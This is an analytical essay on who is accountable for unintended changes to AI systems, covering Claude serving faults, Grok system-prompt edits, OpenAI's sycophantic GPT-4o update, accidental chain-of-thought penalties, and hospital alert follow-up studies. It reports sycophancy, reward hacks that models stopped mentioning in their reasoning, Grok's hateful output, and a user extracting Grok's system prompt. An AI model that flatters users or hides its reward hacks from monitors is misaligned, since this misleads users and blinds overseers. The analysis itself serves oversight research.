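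Anthropic ran Claude on three kinds of chip, made by Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and sold it both directly and through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. It aimed for the same quality everywhere, but the faults affected some services more than others. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. The other two faults affected neither service. A customer using Claude through Google could therefore see no problem while a programmer on Anthropic's own service got repeated bad answers. Anthropic's staff saw varied symptoms that did not point to a single cause.

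### What the engineers could not read

Anthropic's privacy and security controls limit how and when engineers can see users' conversations with Claude, particularly those not submitted as feedback. Anthropic acknowledged that these controls protected users but also kept the engineers who could fix the serving software from seeing conversations they needed to identify or reproduce the faults.

The postmortem does not estimate how many days of delay the controls caused, and they were only one of several causes. Anthropic's standard tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company also had no clear way to connect complaints with recent changes. When negative reports jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately linked them to that day's routing change.

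Reading more conversations would also have helped with some faults more than others. A list of which server handled each request would expose misrouting without revealing what users wrote. Software could count stray Thai characters in English answers and report only the total. The compiler error is the strongest argument for access, because an engineer would want the exact prompt that failed, but that prompt might work the next time. So the controls probably slowed the investigation, but lifting them probably would not have shortened it by weeks.

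There is also a good case for keeping the limits on reading user logs. Users constantly complain about quality, and most complaints reflect ordinary variation. If engineers could read conversations whenever users complained, they could read them almost all the time, including those of people who had not complained.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* describes how a later requirement to store data for 30 days kept companies in regulated industries from using some Claude models. Anthropic wanted the data to detect misuse spread over many sessions and accounts. The companies accepted that reasoning, but would have had to notify their own customers and rewrite contracts. Under a compromise reached in September 2026, logs can stay in the customer's own cloud storage. This protects confidentiality, but an engineer investigating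 a serving fault may need the customer's help to see what happened.

A restriction on reading logs does much less damage than a failure to keep them, because a lab can relax the restriction later but can't recover conversations it never recorded. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a setting intended for internal use had switched off both safety filters and logging on the platforms where contractors talk to Anthropic's models.

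Free access to transcripts also does not guarantee that anyone will read them. The hacking tests that Anthropic reviewed in July 2026 ran on separate infrastructure with no access to customer data, so user privacy did not prevent anyone from reading the transcripts. The first break-ins still went unnoticed for months.

### The remedies of September 2025

Anthropic kept its privacy controls and promised to find faults in other ways. It developed tests that better distinguish a working system from a broken one, and said it would run quality tests continuously on its public systems. It also promised tools for investigating complaints while preserving users' privacy. It added a check for unexpected characters before each release, and replaced approximate top-k with an exact calculation, accepting a small loss of efficiency.

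These remedies suit the faults well. Continuous tests on public servers could have caught the misrouting, which a test on a correctly configured server would not show. But Anthropic did not say whose job it is to connect a rise in complaints with a recent change, or who may reverse a change before anyone has proved the cause.

The company also asked users to keep reporting bad answers through a command in Claude Code or the thumbs-down button in its apps. This is a sensible way to avoid the privacy problem, since the user chooses which conversation to share. Its weakness is that users have to notice the fault and bother to report it. In *Model output quality* (2025), its running log of the incident, Anthropic credits detailed user reports with helping to isolate the first two faults it announced. Three days after that announcement, it added that one of them also affected Opus 3, a problem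 it had recognised from users' complaints.

Software could also analyze conversations that staff are not allowed to read. In a 2026 pilot called Anthropic Insights, three groups of outside researchers designed analyses, and Anthropic ran each group's on about 250,000 conversations after its legal and privacy teams had reviewed the designs. The pilot excluded data from business and API customers, and a fault investigation with the same exclusion would miss many of the people affected. Models could also search the logs. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Palcuie (2026), an Anthropic reliability engineer thanked in the 2025 postmortem, finds them excellent at reading logs but still weak at telling a cause from a coincidence, which engineers had also struggled to do on 29 August 2025.

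### Claude Code in the spring of 2026

Seven months later, Anthropic had to explain another decline. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, again traces complaints to three separate changes, this time in the software around the model:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning Claude did before answering, because long waits made the program appear frozen. It told users about the change, and reversed it on 7 April after they complained.
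- On 26 March, it released a change that was supposed to clear Claude's old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, so Claude kept working while losing track of why it had made earlier choices. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it added a line to the system prompt limiting the length of answers. A broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one measure, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

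Anthropic had much the same difficulty diagnosing these problems. The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline. Anthropic began looking into complaints in early March but found them hard to distinguish from normal variation, and its own tests did not at first reproduce the problem. It said that users who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples made the fixes possible.

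The obstacle this time was that staff and customers were using different software. As InfoQ (2026) notes, many employees used different builds of Claude Code from the public. An internal experiment also made the reasoning bug harder to reproduce, and a change to the display hid it in most sessions even when staff tested the public build. Anthropic has promised that more of its staff will use exactly what customers use. Its account never mentions restricted access to conversations, so the conflict over privacy apparently did not recur.

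The reasoning bug also got past several human and automated reviews. It arose from the way Claude Code, the API and the model's reasoning feature worked together, so a reviewer looking at one part could easily miss it. When Anthropic later gave its automated reviewer all the relevant code, the tool found the bug with Claude Opus 4.7 but not with the older Opus 4.6. Access to that code was evidently not enough by itself, though Anthropic is now giving the reviewer access to more of its code.

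Stella Laurenzo, a director at the chipmaker AMD, analysed her own logs instead of waiting for Anthropic to read them. In 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool uses, she found that Claude had shifted from studying code before changing it to editing straight away. InfoQ judges that the symptoms she reported closely match the postmortem, although it does not confirm every claim. The timing fits less well, because according to VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*, her complaint of 2 April blamed updates made in February, and Anthropic's earliest change dates from March. Without the list of changes, Laurenzo could document a decline but not establish its cause.

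Anthropic now runs a wide set of tests on each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt, a kind of change that also caused trouble at xAI. It also more gradually releases changes that might reduce quality. Its serving work seems more cautious too. TechRepublic's *Anthropic Used Claude to Rebuild Its API in Rust* (2026) describes a week of AI coding followed by months of verification.

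### Telling a fault from a deliberate limit

In both postmortems, Anthropic denied making Claude worse on purpose. In 2025 it denied reducing model quality because of "demand, time of day, or server load", and in April 2026 it wrote more broadly that "We never intentionally degrade our models". The detailed technical explanations make the denials credible for those incidents, but customers had no independent way to check them.

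The broader promise soon became harder to rely on. *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* (Breunig, 2026) quotes the document that accompanied a later model, Claude Fable 5, in which Anthropic announced that it would limit the model's help with AI development in ways users could not see, including by altering their prompts and adjusting the model's internal calculations as it ran. Anthropic dropped the plan after researchers criticized it. Such a limit would have looked much like a serving fault to users.

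Suspicion returned in November 2026, when some users accused Claude of sabotaging their machine-learning work. In *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'*, Pearl (2026) reports a spokesperson's reply that Anthropic does not degrade such answers "at serving time", though it had limited some research skills in training. Anthropic had disclosed those limits when it launched the model. One accuser said that Claude would admit to a mistake, but Breunig rightly does not treat such apologies as evidence.

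Outsiders can check a few serving settings themselves. Zhang, Rando and colleagues show in *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs* that 20 token probabilities from a single request are enough to identify the number format a model uses at the end of its calculation. The method works only when the provider reveals those probabilities, and it would not detect an altered prompt or a request sent to the wrong server.

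## Three unintended changes to models at xAI, OpenAI and Google

Anthropic spent weeks finding out which changes to its serving software had made Claude worse. xAI, OpenAI and Google have each described a case in which the company could identify the change, which leaves open the question of who had the authority to decide on it. At xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, the first change was one line in a system prompt. At OpenAI it was a new version of the model behind ChatGPT, and at Google it was a penalty in a training run.

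### Grok's system prompt in February and May 2025

In February 2025 xAI released Grok 3, a new version of its chatbot. Within days, users found that its system prompt contained an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". According to the technology site eWeek, one user had asked Grok who spread the most disinformation on X, Musk's social network, and told it to print every instruction it was following.

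*xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) quotes a series of posts by Igor Babuschkin, xAI's co-founder and head of engineering. Babuschkin said that an employee had pushed the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation", believing it would help. He said the employee had come from OpenAI and had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet", and that Musk had played no part. xAI removed the line once users pointed it out. Babuschkin did not say when it had gone live, but Grok 3 was only about a week old. In the posts Nolan quotes, he promised no new safeguard because he thought "the system is working as it should": xAI let users read the prompt, and they had caught the mistake.

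Other reports of the same posts complicate this story. eWeek reports that Babuschkin also said code reviewers missed the change, and The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) says it slipped through review before a larger update. If that is right, the change did reach people whose job was to stop it.

The employee may also have thought such edits were normal. That same week, after Grok said that Trump deserved the death penalty, xAI added an instruction to stop it from commenting on the subject until engineers found a permanent fix. Someone who had seen colleagues edit the prompt to fix one embarrassing answer might well do the same for another. Babuschkin said the second edit was against the company's values, but he did not cite a written rule that distinguished it from the first.

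The next change came at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, when someone altered the prompt of the Grok account that replies to posts on X. Grok began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* gives the example of a user who wanted to confirm a baseball player's salary. The behaviour stopped within a few hours, and many of the replies were deleted. xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day before posting an explanation.

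xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" that had directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. "Our existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented", it wrote, in a statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). The company did not name anyone or, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes, say what had happened to the staff involved. This time it promised to add checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review, to publish Grok's system prompts and, as SpaceDaily reports, to set up a round-the-clock monitoring team.

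xAI then posted the prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub. But the explanation had a gap. Grok had also questioned the number of people killed in the Holocaust, and The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) found that xAI had not clarified whether the change of 14 May was responsible for that too.

### Who allowed one person to change the prompt

xAI said that one employee was at fault in February and that somebody acted without authority in May. Both statements may be true, but they do not explain how an unapproved line reached a public product twice in three months.

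xAI promised to make sure that employees could not change the prompt without review, which implies that at least one employee had been able to. That person had custody of the live prompt but not the decision right to change it. Somebody else had granted the access, and somebody had decided whether software would enforce the review or staff would be expected to follow it. xAI did not identify any of these people, even by role.

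In xAI's defense, most companies leave a few engineers with a way around the normal process, because a harmful fault may need fixing at night, and a determined insider with that access can abuse it. If the person who made the May change was such an insider, they could have betrayed the trust of a reasonably careful company. xAI has not said whether this is what happened.

The reply is weaker for May than for February, however. Thompson argued that ignorance does not excuse an official who should have expected a common kind of fault, and after February xAI's leaders knew that an unapproved political instruction had got into the prompt and past the reviewers. Babuschkin concluded at the time that the system had worked. A company that attributes a failure to one person's unfamiliarity with its culture has little reason to examine its access controls. Equifax similarly blamed a single employee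 after its 2017 data breach.

Babuschkin was right that an open prompt is a useful check, since outsiders found the line before xAI did, but they could find it only after it had affected answers. The Decoder points out that the prompt contained an instruction never to display it. Babuschkin described the instruction as a precaution against the prompt appearing in answers by accident.

By April, Grok had stopped naming Musk and Trump as the biggest spreaders of misinformation on X. The Decoder got the same cautious answer from Grok 2 and Grok 3 however it phrased the question, and took this as a sign of deliberate modification. Grok's answers are the only evidence for this. If the inference is correct, someone with authority had achieved roughly what the February employee wanted, and the objection in February was at least partly to how the employee had done it.

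### The retired instructions of July 2025

xAI's account of the July incident has no culprit at all. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, the company updated code that feeds into Grok's replies on X. According to the statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the update unexpectedly brought back a set of "deprecated" instructions, meaning ones that xAI had retired. Grok went on to post antisemitic comments and call itself "MechaHitler". The update was live for 16 hours before xAI temporarily disabled the account's replies.

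To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, experiments in which engineers remove part of a system and see whether its behaviour changes. Willison (2025) quotes the three instructions xAI identified. One told Grok to be blunt and not to fear offending politically correct people. Another told it to understand the tone of a post and reflect it in the reply. The third told it to answer like a human, keep the exchange engaging and avoid repeating what the post said.

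A reviewer could have read all three without seeing much danger. Their effect depended on the posts Grok was answering, because a chatbot that reflects the tone of a hateful post will write something hateful. To catch the problem, xAI would probably have needed to test the prompt on hostile posts before deploying it, as well as review the text.

The timing also raises doubts about the promises made in May. xAI says it noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July and began investigating at once. Sixteen hours from 11 p.m. is 3 p.m. the next day, so Grok probably kept posting for at least three hours after staff knew of the problem. In the passages that Engadget and Willison quote, xAI does not say who had the authority to switch the account off, or whether the round-the-clock team was watching overnight.

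A change to Grok's published prompt may have been a second cause. PolitiFact reports that xAI had added new lines to it over the preceding holiday weekend, including an instruction not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that the company removed this instruction on Tuesday, 8 July. Musk then offered another explanation, that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

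xAI's experiments pointed to the retired lines, and they are better evidence than the order of events. Outsiders cannot repeat them, however, and the published line closely resembles one of the three that xAI blamed. If it contributed, then part of the cause was an instruction that xAI had put into the prompt on purpose, and a stricter rule against unauthorised changes would have let it through. Publication did not help either, since anyone could read the line before Grok's outburst. xAI's remedy was to delete the old code, restructure the system and publish the new prompt.

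### OpenAI's flattering update of April 2025

OpenAI put an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, through its normal release process and rolled it out on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of OpenAI's two postmortems, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

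The second postmortem, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how the model became sycophantic. Several weighted reward signals scored the model's answers during training. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down often means something went wrong, but people also tend to give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them.

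A small change in the weight given to user ratings can change which answer scores higher. In an invented example, a frank answer scores 0.9 on the older signals and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.7 and 0.9. If user ratings make up 20% of the total, the frank answer scores higher, by 0.80 to 0.74. At 30%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.76 to 0.75, and training begins to reinforce flattery. OpenAI has not published the real weights.

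OpenAI's update also included improvements to how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change looked beneficial when staff tested it separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. This is a mild form of the problem of many hands, because everyone who had worked on one of the changes could truthfully report that it was an improvement.

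Before the launch, OpenAI had evidence from three main sources on how the model behaved:

- **Offline tests**, which use fixed sets of questions, generally looked good. None of the tests used for release decisions measured sycophancy.
- **A trial with a small number of users**, who received the new version so that OpenAI could compare it with the old one, suggested that they liked it.
- **Expert testers**, experienced model designers who talk to each new model before launch, were less happy. Some said that it "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.

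The user trial was weaker evidence than it looked because it counted, among other things, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the kind of approval the model had just learned to seek. A model that had learned to flatter would be expected to do well. The testers' judgement did not depend on those ratings, so there was reason to give it more weight.

OpenAI writes that "we" had to decide whether the testers' impressions alone were enough reason to hold back the update. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and is unusually plain in admitting that this "was the wrong call". It does not say which person or committee made the decision, or whether the testers took part.

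The decision was also less foolish than it now appears. The testers' unease was vague, and OpenAI does not say how often testers had felt uneasy about an update that turned out to be fine. If such false alarms happened every month, discounting another warning would be understandable. The lack of a test for sycophancy is harder to excuse. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy, and staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. Its researchers were already studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

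By Sunday 27 April it was clear that the model was misbehaving. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, and the restoration took about 24 hours. The flattering version was therefore in use for four to five days, counting from when the first users received it until everyone had been switched back.

In its first postmortem, OpenAI promised changes to training techniques and system prompts, and more guardrails. In the second, it also changed its rules for releases. Until then, the tests that could block a launch had mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, while those for deception and hallucination (making up facts) had served more to track progress. OpenAI now said that problems with behaviour and personality could also block a launch, even if the only evidence was a proxy measure or an expert's impression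 and the user trial looked good. It would explicitly approve the model's behaviour before each launch. It also planned to add sycophancy tests, offer some updates first to volunteers in an early trial, and announce even subtle updates with their known limitations.

These rules would have made the April launch harder to justify. They establish grounds for blocking a launch, but OpenAI did not say who has the authority to block one. An expert tester with a bad feeling about the next model would still have to persuade somebody else to act on it.

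### Google's misapplied penalty

Monitoring a model's chain of thought for signs of cheating works only while the model has little incentive to hide them. If training penalizes a model for writing about a shortcut, it may learn to keep taking shortcuts without mentioning them.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally reached the model's written reasoning as well. A reward hack is a way of scoring well without doing the task properly, such as writing code that recognises a test and prints the expected answer.

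Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the longer account, and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main results. Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by the frequency of hacking-related terms, fell by 61% over the run, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the model's solutions. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The model would have appeared more honest to someone who read only its chain of thought, even though its work was getting worse.

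The 61% refers to words, not to the share of hacks a monitor would have missed. The share of hacks the model mentioned fell from 88.8% to 63.6%, so a monitor would still have had a chance of catching most of them. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the scoring, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty is the likely cause of the drop. Google studied one small run that was not part of any production model, and the effect may differ in size in a larger run.

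In the passage Cheng quotes, Google does not disclose who owned the setting, how the penalty came to reach the reasoning, or how long it took anyone to notice. These details may not matter much for a small experiment, since one researcher could have controlled the whole setup. They matter more at OpenAI and Anthropic, where similar mistakes affected models that the public used.

OpenAI had a policy against scoring the chain of thought during training, but did not know its staff were breaking it until a new automated system detected the problem. The system found that graders had seen the chain of thought in some of the training for several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI detected no clear loss in how well monitors could read these models' reasoning, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

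Anthropic made the mistake more than once. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (CoT stands for chain of thought) describes a technical error that exposed the model's reasoning to the reward system in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate error had already exposed a much smaller share of Opus 4.6's reasoning, and Redwood argues that Anthropic should have reworked its process after finding it. An earlier model, Opus 4, was also affected, apparently because Anthropic's priorities about avoiding such training were unclear.

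Redwood's explanation is that many groups were building training tasks in parallel, any of them could make the mistake, and nobody was directly responsible for checking that none had. Redwood labels this as speculation. It fits the facts, but so does the possibility that someone was responsible for checking and did it badly.

The suggested remedy is the same whichever is true. Someone could read 100 random samples of the exact input to the reward system. If 8% of all samples contained reasoning that should not be there, the chance of finding at least one would be above 99.9%. For the smaller error, which affected fewer than one sample in 10,000, the chance would be at most about 1%. An automatic test would be better at catching that error. It would change only the reasoning in a transcript, score the transcript again and check whether the score changed. Redwood estimates that a fairly reliable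 process would have taken a couple of person-weeks to build, which is little work if the estimate is roughly correct.

The same post praised OpenAI for seemingly keeping its models' reasoning out of training. OpenAI's later discovery showed that this praise was too generous, although Redwood had heard that people at OpenAI were putting a lot of effort into keeping the reasoning out. OpenAI then gave Redwood an early draft of its findings. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis and says that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident had caused. The first draft had left out crucial information, and OpenAI added answers to the most important questions after Redwood raised them. Redwood could not impose consequences, but it could ask for more information and expect a reply,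 which xAI's and ChatGPT's users could not.

### Permission, judgement and checking

The February and May incidents at xAI happened because people could make changes they weren't authorized to make. The natural remedy is software that blocks a new prompt from going live until a second person approves it, ideally with a signed record of who approved it. But a reviewer can still miss a bad change, as apparently happened in February, when reviewers had a chance to catch the unauthorized line and didn't.

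OpenAI's failure with GPT-4o was an error of judgement. Whoever approved the launch presumably had the authority to do so and had seen the relevant evidence, including the testers' doubts. Requiring a second signature might have changed nothing, because the second person would have seen the same encouraging results. OpenAI would have done better to decide in advance how much weight to give a tester's objection and who had to answer it.

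Nobody had decided to penalise the reasoning in Google's training run, so there was no proposal to approve or reject. This was a failure of checking. A lab can catch such a mistake only by looking at what the training system did, and it has to make that somebody's job. On xAI's account, the July incident was also a failure of checking, since the retired instructions came back as a side effect of an update to something else.

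The cases also differ in how easily the company could undo the change. xAI could delete a line from a prompt within hours. OpenAI needed about a day to restore the earlier GPT-4o, and could do so only because it had kept the old weights. A lab that has trained on the chain of thought may have no unaffected version to restore, and Redwood warns that later models can inherit the problem when they learn from an earlier model's outputs. This is a reason for the strictest checks to be on training. But a prompt change affects every user at once, and xAI's did the most public damage of the three even though it was the easiest to undo.

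Strict approval rules can delay urgent fixes. OpenAI's quickest remedy for the flattering model was a change to the system prompt late on a Sunday night, and a rule that required several days of review would have prolonged the harm. A lab could allow one engineer to make an urgent change that expires within a day unless a second person approves it. The February instruction at xAI would then have needed a second person's approval to stay in place for more than a day.

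## Hospital test results that nobody followed up

Most of what outsiders know about the AI incidents comes from the companies involved, and each is a single case. Hospitals face a similar problem thousands of times a year. One clinician orders a test, someone else interprets it, and a third person may be caring for the patient by the time an abnormal result arrives. Hospitals record many of these steps, so researchers can count how often nobody follows up.

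Two studies from 2009 come from a veterans' hospital in Houston, Texas. In the first, many warnings each reached two clinicians, and sometimes neither responded. In the second, a wrong setting sent warnings to laboratory staff, who had no reason to think the patient's doctor had not received them.

### When two clinicians receive the same alert

*Timely Follow-Up of Abnormal Diagnostic Imaging Test Results in an Outpatient Setting* (Singh, Thomas and colleagues) examined 123,638 outpatient scans and X-rays from November 2007 to June 2008. Radiologists marked 1,196 as abnormal enough to need action, and the record system alerted the clinician who had ordered the test. As a safeguard, the hospital had the system also alert the patient's regular doctor if that clinician was a trainee, a specialist or a stand-in.

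Four weeks after each alert, a reviewer searched the patient's record for any response, such as a further test or a call to the patient. If the reviewer found none, the researchers telephoned the clinician in case someone had acted without recording it. They counted an alert sent to two people as followed up if either had acted.

Nobody had followed up 92 of the alerts (7.7%) in time. Of these, 26 eventually led to a new diagnosis, including 11 cancers. A clinician had opened the alert in 71 of the 92 cases, much as OpenAI's responders investigated the alert of June 2026 and let the run continue. Clinicians failed to follow up in time on 7.3% of opened alerts and 9.7% of unopened ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

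More surprisingly, Singh and colleagues found that alerts were more likely to be missed when they went to two clinicians, which was meant as a safeguard. After adjusting for the type of scan, the kind of clinician and other factors, the odds of a miss (missed alerts divided by alerts followed up) were 1.99 times as high. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.06 to 3.48, so the true odds could be only slightly higher or more than three times as high.

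An invented example shows how far this is from what a safeguard should do. Suppose one recipient misses 5% of alerts. If a second recipient is just as careful and acts independently, both will miss the same alert only 0.25% of the time (5% of 5%). But an odds ratio of 1.99 raises a 5% miss rate to about 9.5%. For two independent and equally careful people to miss 9.5% of alerts together, each must miss about 31% alone, up from 5%.

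Other combinations would give the same total. For example, one clinician might act 90.5% of the time while the other always leaves it to the first. Their failures may also not be independent, since an ambiguous report could mislead both. The example shows only that the second recipient did not add the protection expected from simple arithmetic.

The hospital's unadjusted figures make the same comparison:

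| Outcome | One recipient (589 alerts) | Two recipients (607 alerts) | Two recipients, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody opened the alert | 71 (12%) | 146 (24%) | about 1.5% |
| Nobody followed up in time | 39 (6.6%) | 53 (8.7%) | about 0.4% |

### Why the study cannot establish the cause

Singh and colleagues suggest that each clinician may have assumed the other was dealing with the result. Seven of the clinicians they telephoned volunteered that somebody else was responsible. This evidence is direct but limited, because the researchers did not ask everyone.

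The hospital also did not assign second alerts at random. It sent one when someone other than the regular doctor had ordered the test, and those cases may be harder to follow up for reasons unrelated to the second alert. Trainees, for example, spent only half a day to a day in the clinic every two weeks, and the regular doctor might know little about why a specialist had ordered a scan.

Statistical adjustment helps only partly. Before adjustment, the gap between 6.6% and 8.7% was small enough to be chance (p = 0.17), so the doubling depends on the model. Adjustment requires comparing double alerts with single alerts from similar clinicians, but under the hospital's rule a specialist's order should rarely have produced a single alert. In the same model, emergency department orders had about half the odds of a miss of primary care orders, though with a wide margin of error. Doubling those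 odds makes a double alert from the emergency department about as likely to go unanswered as a single alert in primary care.

There is therefore good evidence that a second recipient gave little of the expected protection, and weaker evidence that it made matters worse. The first finding alone is a problem for a lab that copies its alerts to several teams and counts each team as another layer of defence.

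Clinicians also had too many alerts. PSNet, a US patient-safety website, summarises a survey in which family doctors in the veterans' system reported an average of 63 a day, and most said this was more than they could manage. *Understanding the management of electronic test result notifications in the outpatient setting* reports that doctors in its focus groups considered many of the alerts unnecessary. Overload and shared responsibility probably reinforce each other. A doctor with 63 alerts a day has to skip some, and it is tempting to skip copies of results that a colleague ordered. Sending those copies also adds to the number of alerts each doctor receives.

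### Why a phone call worked better

Clinicians missed 84 of 745 results after only an electronic alert, compared with 3 of 206 when a radiologist also spoke to a clinician (odds ratio 0.12). These figures exclude patients who were later admitted to hospital. The radiologists mostly called about emergencies, which a clinician would have been more likely to act on anyway.

Meyer, Murphy and Singh (2016), in *Communicating Findings of Delayed Diagnostic Evaluation to Primary Care Providers*, offer a better test, because their calls were not reserved for emergencies. Software searched patients' records for possible signs of cancer that nobody had followed up, and the researchers then contacted the patient's clinician in stages:

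1. A secure email led to follow-up within a week in 41 of 369 cases (11%).
2. If it did not, the researchers made up to three calls to the clinician or a nurse. This led to follow-up in 225 of 328 cases (69%).
3. If nobody could be reached, they told the clinic's director, which led to follow-up in 5 of 11 cases.

Calling a nurse worked as well as calling the clinician. The researchers did not randomly assign patients to an email or a call, and by the time of the call the clinician had already had one reminder and an extra week. But the clinicians who ignored the email were not the easiest to persuade, so the difference between emails and calls is still impressive. The researchers did test the whole procedure in a randomised comparison. By the final review, 73% of patients whose clinicians they contacted had received an evaluation, compared with 52% of those whose clinicians they did not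 contact.

The email results suggest that having a single recipient is not enough. Each message went to one clinician, about that clinician's own patient, and usually had no effect within a week. *Specifying pathway requirements for mobile outreach cancer testing before rollout*, a 2026 study, distinguishes sending information from accepting responsibility for the next step. An email only sends information, whereas a caller can also ask the recipient what they intend to do.

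Automatically notifying more people did not solve the problem either. In a trial reported by Dalal, Schaffer and Gershanik (2018) in *The Impact of Automated Notification on Follow-up of Actionable Tests*, software notified both the hospital doctor and the family doctor about results that arrived after a patient had gone home. Even with these notifications, only 60% of the results that called for action had any documented follow-up. The trial compared notifying both doctors with usual care, not with notifying only one doctor, so it cannot show whether notifying the second doctor helped.

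### A setting that sent results to the wrong person

The second Houston study concerned a test for hidden blood in stool, used to screen for bowel cancer. Two weeks after a positive result, 40% of the alerts had no documented response, although all of the patients were eligible for a colonoscopy. To find out why, Singh, Wilson and colleagues (2009) interviewed laboratory, primary care and computing staff and tracked 490 alerts (*Improving follow-up of abnormal cancer screens using electronic health records*).

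Patients took a test card home, and many never returned it, so the laboratory created an electronic order only when a card came back. If the card did not name the doctor, technicians could not easily look the name up, because they used a different ordering system, so they entered a member of the laboratory staff as having ordered the test. This should have been harmless, because the software was supposed to copy every high-priority alert to the patient's regular doctor.

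A wrong setting left the regular doctor off the list of recipients in these cases. Before the repair, 117 of 360 positive results, about a third, went only to the laboratory. The doctors did not know these alerts existed, so they had no reason to notice that one was missing, and the laboratory staff saw the alerts arriving as usual. Anthropic and its testing partner Irregular were in a similar position in 2026, when each relied on a mistaken assumption about the other's part of the setup.

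On 28 November 2008 the hospital corrected the setting. The share of these results without follow-up after 30 days fell from 29.9% to 5.4% and stayed low for the four months that the researchers kept measuring. Among results that had always gone to the right doctor, the share was 4.5% before and 6.6% after. This comparison makes the study more convincing than most before-and-after studies, because if doctors had simply become more diligent, both groups should have improved. However, the sample after the correction was small, and 5.4% is only three of 55 patients.

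In the two Houston studies, clinicians missed results at similar rates once the results had reached the right doctors. The rate was 7.7% in the imaging study and about one in twenty in the screening study, where faulty delivery had caused most of the misses. A delivery fault can cause a large cluster of misses, but after it is repaired, clinicians still miss some results at the ordinary rate.

After the repair, these screening alerts also had two recipients, the laboratory employee and the doctor, yet doctors missed no more of them than of the others. This may be because nobody would expect a laboratory technician to arrange a colonoscopy. If so, the number of recipients matters less than whether each could plausibly think the other was responsible. Fifty-five alerts are too few to establish this.

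Singh and colleagues could not determine when or how the wrong setting got into the system. They found no patient whose cancer diagnosis had been delayed. Without a date, though, nobody could know how many earlier results had not reached their intended recipients, or who had made or approved the change. With a dated record of configuration changes, they could have answered much of this. Anthropic, by contrast, could date each of its 2025 serving faults to the day.

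### Warnings that disappear without an error message

Newer software can also misdirect results. In 2022 the US Department of Veterans Affairs Office of Inspector General (VA OIG) reported that a new record system had sent thousands of orders for medical care to an "unknown queue". The supplier, Oracle Cerner, had not told users that the queue existed. Clinical reviewers identified 149 cases of harm, including two of major harm.

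The inspectors' follow-up is a good example of independent assurance, meaning checks by people who do not report to those whose work they check. In June 2022 the official in charge of the new system told them that the repair was complete and that the queue held 28 orders on average. According to VA OIG, the inspectors had looked at the queue themselves that morning, and their findings contradicted the official's statement.

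Some warnings disappear because of a deliberate design choice. *Electronic referrals for ongoing care* (2026), a report by England's health safety investigator, HSSIB, describes how the national referral system removes a patient from a hospital's worklist after 180 days without action. The system's designers introduced this rule so that long lists would not slow the service down. As a result, some patients dropped off the list before anyone had booked them an appointment, and the hospitals did not know. HSSIB also found referrals that had vanished for reasons nobody could identify.

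Links between organisations can also fail. Sharp (2026) reports in *Hospital discharge letter crisis a "risk to patient safety"* that about 7,300 letters from Jersey's hospital failed to reach family doctors because of a problem with another company's linking software. Connors (2026) reports in *Technical glitch prevented doctors from seeing thousands of lab results* that in November, family doctors in a Canadian province could not see thousands of laboratory results.

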